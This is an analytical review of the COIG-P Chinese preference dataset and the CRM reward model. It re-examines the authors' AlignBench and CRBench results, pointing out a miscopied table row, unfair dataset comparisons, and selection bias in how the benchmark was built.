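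| AlignBench score | Printed in both comparisons | Qwen2-7B-Instruct after COIG-P | Infinity-Instruct Qwen2-7B after COIG-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.37 |
| Reasoning average | 4.98 | 4.98 | 4.83 |
| Mathematics | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.30 |
| Logic | 4.38 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Language average | 5.96 | 5.96 | 5.92 |
| Basic language tasks | 5.07 | 5.07 | 5.47 |
| Chinese understanding | 5.86 | 5.86 | 5.41 |
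| Open-ended questions | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.89 |
| Writing | 6.12 | 6.12 | 6.07 |
| Role play | 6.35 | 6.35 | 6.16 |
| Professional knowledge | 5.56 | 5.56 | 5.49 |

Two different models would not match on eleven figures by chance. Both comparisons use the Infinity-Instruct row for the untrained backbone, so the team most likely copied the wrong COIG-P row. The mistake is in the 2025 preprint by Wu and colleagues and remains in the 2026 paper.

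The table below uses the matching row instead. Every model in it started from the Infinity-Instruct version of Qwen2-7B.

| Training data | Pairs | Overall | Reasoning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COIG-P, all domains (corrected)** | 1,006,946 | 5.37 | 4.83 | 5.92 |
| COIG-P, Novel only | 34,483 | 5.29 | 4.98 | 5.60 |
| ZAKE | 77,000 | 5.11 | 4.63 | 5.60 |
| COIG-P, Chat only | 702,398 | 4.97 | 4.44 | 5.50 |
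| *No further training* | – | 4.96 | 4.46 | 5.46 |
| COIG-P, Role only | 19,363 | 4.87 | 4.37 | 5.38 |
| COIG-P, Logic only | 54,617 | 4.87 | 4.36 | 5.37 |
| COIG-P, Math only | 155,872 | 4.76 | 4.37 | 5.14 |
| Zhihu-Rlhf-3k | 3,000 | 4.75 | 4.16 | 5.33 |
| Huozi | 16,000 | 4.75 | 4.32 | 5.17 |
| COIG-P, Code only | 40,213 | 4.72 | 4.24 | 5.20 |
| RLHF-CN | 344,000 | 3.79 | 3.41 | 4.17 |
| CVALUES | 145,000 | 3.54 | 3.22 | 3.86 |

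COIG-P still ranks first, but its lead over ZAKE shrinks from 0.36 to 0.26, and its lead over its own Novel domain shrinks from 0.18 to 0.08. With the corrected row, COIG-P adds about half a point in only two of the eight categories, mathematics and open-ended questions, whereas Wu and colleagues report a gain of that size in most categories.

### Why did the Novel pairs do so well?

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on a mix of domains works better than training on any single one. The mix does score highest overall, but its lead of 0.08 over Novel alone is too small to rely on. Training on Novel alone also gives better results on reasoning and uses only 3% of the pairs.

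Training on the story-continuation pairs raised the mathematics score from 4.65 to 5.74, while training on the Math pairs raised it only to 4.78. The Logic pairs lowered the logic score from 4.27 to 3.87, and the Role pairs slightly lowered the role-play score. So most of what the model learned from these pairs was not the skill their domain is named for.

In the preprint, the team suggests that the Novel pairs improved basic language ability, which then improved reasoning, but they did not test this explanation. They put the gain in basic language at 0.71, but the scores in their table, 5.03 and 5.69, give 0.66. They seem to have subtracted the backbone's score for Chinese understanding, 4.98, instead of its score for basic language. Another possibility is that the Novel pairs taught the model to write longer answers, which would leave more room for working in a mathematics problem. Comparing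 answer lengths would be an easy check, but the team does not report them.

Training on the 700,000 Chat pairs alone, 70% of the total, moved the overall score by only 0.01. Most of the benefit must come from the other 30%, or from combining the domains. The number of pairs seems to contribute little. In a test of the reward model described in the next section, the same backbone reached about 5.3 with pairs from only 1,000 queries.

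### How fair is the comparison with other datasets?

The other datasets differ from COIG-P in size, subject and source. COIG-P has 13 times as many pairs as ZAKE and more than 300 times as many as Zhihu-Rlhf-3k. A fair test of label quality would use equal numbers of pairs from each dataset, which Wu and colleagues did not do. They also don't report whether they adjusted the learning rate for each dataset. A learning rate that suits one dataset can damage a model trained on another, which might explain the fall from 4.96 to 3.54.

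CVALUES is at a further disadvantage because it focuses on safety and responsibility, and Liu and colleagues deliberately kept sensitive queries out of AlignBench. A model that had learned from CVALUES to decline dangerous requests would get no credit for it, and would lose marks if it became too cautious with ordinary ones. The low score is a reason not to use CVALUES alone for general training, but it does not show that the labels are bad. RLHF-CN may have been at the same disadvantage, since its name suggests a Chinese version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which about a quarter of the pairs concern harmlessness.

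ZAKE is the most informative comparison because it did improve the model. COIG-P scored higher than ZAKE in all eight categories, though by only 0.01 in mathematics. This is reasonable evidence that COIG-P was the most useful of the tested Chinese preference datasets for raising AlignBench scores, but it doesn't show that the labelling method was the reason.

### Could the models have learned to please the judge?

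GPT-4o helped write and label COIG-P, and it also graded the AlignBench answers. The benchmark's reference answers began as drafts by its predecessor, GPT-4. A model trained on COIG-P could pick up habits that GPT-4o rates highly and score higher without people finding its answers any better. Liu and colleagues list among the possible biases of their method that a judge may favour long answers and its own answers.

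One of the printed examples shows how hard it is to separate style from quality. Asked how the loss-making website Zhihu could turn a profit, Infinity-Instruct Llama3-8B without COIG-P training gives a single rambling paragraph that blames the losses on Zhihu's sources of income. After training on COIG-P, it gives six numbered points under bold headings, such as new sources of revenue and foreign markets. The new answer is plainly better, but it also has the layout that chat models favour. The Infinity-Instruct version of Qwen2-7B improved most on open-ended questions, by 0.86 points, and Liu and colleagues expect good answers in this category to be long and detailed.

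Style is a less convincing explanation for the gains in mathematics and logic, where the judge can compare the result with a reference. Another printed example asks where a reader will expect to find a bookmark that they left on page 120 and a friend moved to page 145 while they were away. The untrained model answers 145. The trained model correctly answers 120, although its explanation switches between "I" and "you". All five backbones improved in both reasoning categories, so at least some of the gain is probably real.

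Wu and colleagues report no blind human comparison of answers from before and after training, though one would have helped to settle the matter. They also report no results on a second benchmark, and do not describe checking whether COIG-P contained any AlignBench queries, which had been public since 2023.

### Use by other researchers

No one outside the team appears to have published results from training a chat model on COIG-P. In May 2026, the Hugging Face page for Wu and colleagues' paper listed six models and four datasets citing it, and those it named were M-A-P's own.

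*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an outside study of reward models, compares COIG-P with many other preference datasets. COIG-P averaged 68.3 over seven scores, showing no clear advantage over the older and smaller UltraFeedback, which averaged 68.8. The best of the mixtures made for the open OLMo 2 models reached 69.4. Two collections of human votes from the LMArena website did worse than COIG-P, averaging 62.5 and 61.7.

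## The Chinese reward model and the benchmark built to test it

Wu and colleagues wanted a cheaper judge than GPT-4o, so they trained the 8-billion-parameter Chinese Reward Model (CRM) on COIG-P. To test it, they built the Chinese Reward Benchmark (CRBench) from 1,040 COIG-P pairs that students had approved. CRM beats five other reward models on CRBench, but a benchmark made this way favours a model trained on COIG-P's labels.

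### Why train a small scorer?

COIG-P's judges had to score about 1.4 million answers, fifteen for each of 92,784 queries. Wu and colleagues argue that the cost of running commercial models such as GPT-4o, or large open ones such as Qwen2.5-72B, holds back the development of Chinese datasets. A small model that gave similar scores would remove most of that cost.

The Chinese reward model (CRM) is based on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and was trained with the Bradley–Terry formula to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. It reads a query and an answer and outputs only a score, which makes it much faster than COIG-P's judges, which had to write an analysis of each answer before scoring it.

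In their 2025 preprint, Wu and colleagues say they trained the Chinese reward model (CRM) on half of COIG-P and kept the rest for testing. M-A-P's Hugging Face collection includes COIG-P-CRM, a set of 484,000 pairs, or 48% of the total, which is presumably the training half. Training took about 100 GPU hours, compared with the 400 or 800 the team reports for each chat model. The finished model, M-A-P's *CRM_llama3*, is a 15 GB download and fits on a single A800 graphics processor.

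CRM took 40 GPU hours to score 430,000 samples, or about three samples per second per GPU. At that speed, it could score every answer in COIG-P in about 130 GPU hours. The team gives no time or price for the same work with GPT-4o, so the size of the saving is unknown, though it is probably large.

### How the students built CRBench

Wu and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs from COIG-P and hired three postgraduate students to go through them, with two domains each. A student kept a pair if it met three conditions:

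- The query was well formed and avoided sensitive topics such as sex and politics.
- The chosen answer was correct.
- The chosen answer fitted human preferences better than the rejected one.

The students stopped once the total passed 1,000 pairs. Logic (375 pairs) and Math (274) make up 62% of CRBench, compared with 21% of COIG-P. Chat makes up 12% of CRBench, compared with 70% of COIG-P.

The team's description of the 5,000 pairs as a random selection can't be quite right, because a purely random draw would contain about 271 Logic pairs, and CRBench has 375 even after the students dropped some. The team may have drawn similar numbers from each domain, or drawn queries first and then pairs.

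The number of pairs the students rejected is also unknown. If they approved 91%, as in the earlier check of 240 pairs, they would have reached 1,040 approved pairs after seeing about 1,145 and never looked at most of the 5,000. The rejection rate would have shown, from a larger sample, how often COIG-P's labels are wrong. Each domain had only one student, so every pair in CRBench rests on one person's judgment.

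CRBench may also overlap with CRM's training data, even if all of it came from the half of the dataset that CRM wasn't trained on. The team doesn't say whether it split the dataset by query or by pair. Each query has 11 pairs on average, so with a random split by pair, almost every query in CRBench would also appear in CRM's training data, often with the same answers. CRM could then have learned which of those answers the judge had scored highly.

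### Scores on CRBench

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. The last column is calculated from the others and weights the six domains equally.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Logic | Math | Code | Role | Novel | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 96.1 | 88.3 | 72.6 | 98.0 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
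| Claude 3.5 | 74.1 | 86.8 | 74.7 | 61.7 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 70.4 | 76.8 |
| **CRM** | 69.7 | 79.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 92.1 | 43.8 | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 65.9 | 86.8 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 90.1 | 53.8 | 49.4 | 67.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 55.7 | 62.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 55.6 | 34.1 | 54.9 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 34.6 | 52.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 76.0 | 52.0 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 35.0 | 34.6 | 54.2 |
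| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 44.1 | 58.9 | 44.3 | 42.0 | 46.5 | 41.3 | 27.2 | 43.3 |

The other reward models in the table all date from 2024, so it doesn't show how CRM compares with newer ones. Some were also trained on far less data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the second release of the smaller Skywork model used 80,000 pairs, about a sixth as many as CRM.

CRM leads RM-Mistral by 3.8 points, or 40 pairs. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, and smaller if they tend to fail on the same pairs. The lead also depends on the mix of domains, and shrinks to 1.9 points if they are weighted equally. With COIG-P's own weights, RM-Mistral would win by about 80% to 76%, because it does better in Chat. Its advantage there is odd, since most of COIG-P consists of Chat pairs.

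Wu and colleagues call the gap between CRM and the commercial models relatively small, citing the 4.4-point difference between CRM and Claude 3.5. GPT-4o is 17 points ahead of CRM, which they acknowledge among the limitations of the 2026 paper. Even GPT-4o scores only 73% in Math. The students required the chosen answer to be correct but did not require the rejected one to be wrong, so some Math pairs may contain two correct solutions.

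CRM's worst domain is Role, where it agrees with the label on 35 of 80 pairs (43.75%). This is below the 50% expected by chance, but with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval is 33–55%, so its true accuracy may be no different from chance. Role supplies under 2% of COIG-P's pairs, so CRM had few Role examples to train on.

Reward models that output only a number may also be badly suited to judging creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests them on pairs that differ in subjective appeal but not in objective quality. They got 52.7% right, while reward models that first write out their reasoning got 81.8%. A specialised reward model can do well on role play, though. Youtu-RoleRM averages 88.32 on the benchmark from *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), according to the *RoleRMBench Leaderboard*.

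### The pairs missing from CRBench

The main problem with CRBench is that it leaves out pairs on which people and the judge model disagreed. The judge scored the answers first, and the one with the higher score became the chosen answer. The students who reviewed the pairs could approve that label or drop the pair, but they could not swap the answers, so a pair was lost whenever a student preferred the answer the judge had rejected.

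Suppose, for example, that people agree with the judge on 80 of 100 pairs and prefer the other answer in the remaining 20. Model A always chooses the judge's preferred answer. Model B chooses the answer people prefer 90% of the time, whether or not the judge prefers it too.

| Invented example | Accuracy on all 100 pairs | Accuracy on the 80 approved pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 100% |
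| Model B | 90% | 90% |

Model B predicts people's preferences more accurately, but model A scores higher on the approved pairs because all of its mistakes were in the 20 pairs that the students dropped.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are in a similar position to model A because both were among COIG-P's eight judges, though each probably labelled only about an eighth of the queries. CRM was trained on the labels of all eight. The other five reward models came out before COIG-P and were not used to make it.

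The students' review must still have removed many of the judges' mistakes, because for each pair a student read the query, checked that the chosen answer was correct and agreed that it was better. A model that scores the rejected answer higher therefore contradicts a person's judgment as well as a judge's label, so CRM's low score in Role points to a real weakness. High scores are harder to interpret, since they may come partly from a model having the same preferences as the judges. The students also appear to have seen the judge's label before deciding, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

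### The same models on other tests

Wen and colleagues avoided this problem in CheemsBench by having people rank unlabelled answers. They tested GPT-4o and the same reward models as Wu and colleagues, though possibly a different version of the smaller Skywork model. Wen and colleagues used its second release, and Wu and colleagues do not name a version.

| Model | CRBench | CheemsBench, open prompts | CheemsBench, user instructions |
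|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 64.0% | 72.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 65.9% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 55.7% | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 55.6% | 73.4% | 68.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 72.1% | 70.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 44.1% | 71.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-4o no longer has its large lead. It does worse than all five reward models on open prompts and comes second on user instructions. This would be expected if CRBench inflates the judges' scores, but the two tests also differ in other ways, including their queries and how close the answers are in quality.

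The reward models' low scores on CRBench are harder to explain. COIG-P's minimum score gap should make its pairs easier than CheemsBench's, yet ArmoRM falls from about 70% to 44%, which is worse than guessing. The missing pairs can't fully explain this, because the students agreed with the labels that remain. The students may have leaned towards the labels they saw, or the team may have run some of the models incorrectly, for example with the wrong input format.

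CRBench also looks unusual next to the English RewardBench, where Wen and colleagues list 93.8% for the larger Skywork model and 90.4% for ArmoRM. The switch to Chinese probably explains only part of the drop on CRBench, since both models score above 67% on CheemsBench, which is also in Chinese.

Independent tests could settle some of this, but nobody outside the team appears to have published results for CRM, or for any newer reward model on CRBench. M-A-P's collection page lists 12 downloads for CRBench and 29 for COIG-P-CRM.

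### Using CRM to select training pairs

Wu and colleagues also tested CRM on selecting pairs, the job they built it for. They had CRM and GPT-4o each select pairs for the 1,000 queries from their experiment on score gaps, then trained the Infinity-Instruct version of Qwen2-7B on each selection. The model trained on CRM's pairs scored 5.26 on AlignBench, and the one trained on GPT-4o's pairs scored 5.32 (5.28 in the preprint). With either GPT-4o score, the difference could easily be due to chance.

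It is less clear what CRM had to do, because the preprint and the 2026 paper describe its task differently. In the preprint, the team removes pairs in which CRM scores the chosen answer lower than the rejected one. If the large judges had already labelled those pairs, CRM only had to identify the bad ones. In the 2026 paper, CRM scores the answers itself, and the team then pairs and filters them by the usual rules. This second task would be a much better test of whether CRM can replace a judge.

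But the usual rules discard answers below 5 and require a gap of 2 on the judges' scale from 1 to 10. CRM's scores aren't on that scale, since Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between rewards. The team would have needed to convert them first, but it doesn't describe doing so. CRM's result is 5.26 in both versions, so the team probably ran this part of the test once and changed the description.

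The team also gives no score for a model trained on randomly selected pairs from the same queries, so the test can't show how much either scorer's selection helped.

CRM trails GPT-4o by 17 points on CRBench but by only 0.06 on AlignBench. Wu and colleagues caution that 1,000 queries are too few for much difference to appear, and that a better benchmark score does not necessarily mean better training data.

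*RewardBench 2* (2025) also notes that better evaluation of reward models has not made them correspondingly more useful in training, although scores on its own, harder benchmark do correlate with later performance. *CE-RM*, by Hu, He and colleagues, attributes this mismatch partly to testing judges on pairs of answers, a limitation CRBench shares. Building a dataset like COIG-P requires marking fifteen answers consistently, and a model that can pick the better of two may not be able to do that.

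### How many queries were needed?

The selection test has an implication that Wu and colleagues do not discuss. All the models below started from the same backbone.

| Training data | Queries | AlignBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.96 |
| Pairs selected by CRM | 1,000 | 5.26 |
| Pairs selected by GPT-4o | 1,000 | 5.32 |
| All of COIG-P | 92,784 | 5.37 |

About 1% of the queries produced 73% of the full dataset's gain when CRM selected them and 88% when GPT-4o did. The other 99% added between 0.05 and 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The miscopied score of 5.47 for the full dataset makes the other queries look more valuable than they were.

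These results come from single runs on one small model, and AlignBench may not measure everything a model learns from a larger dataset. The extra pairs might matter more for a reward model, or for rare kinds of query. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that training on 34,483 Novel pairs worked almost as well as training on the whole million.

It also weakens the case for labelling without people. At COIG-P's average of 11 pairs per query, 1,000 queries would yield about 11,000 pairs. Wen and colleagues collected 37,618 human comparisons for CheemsPreference, more than three times as many. The COIG-P team needed language models to label a million pairs, but it has not shown that chat models required that many.
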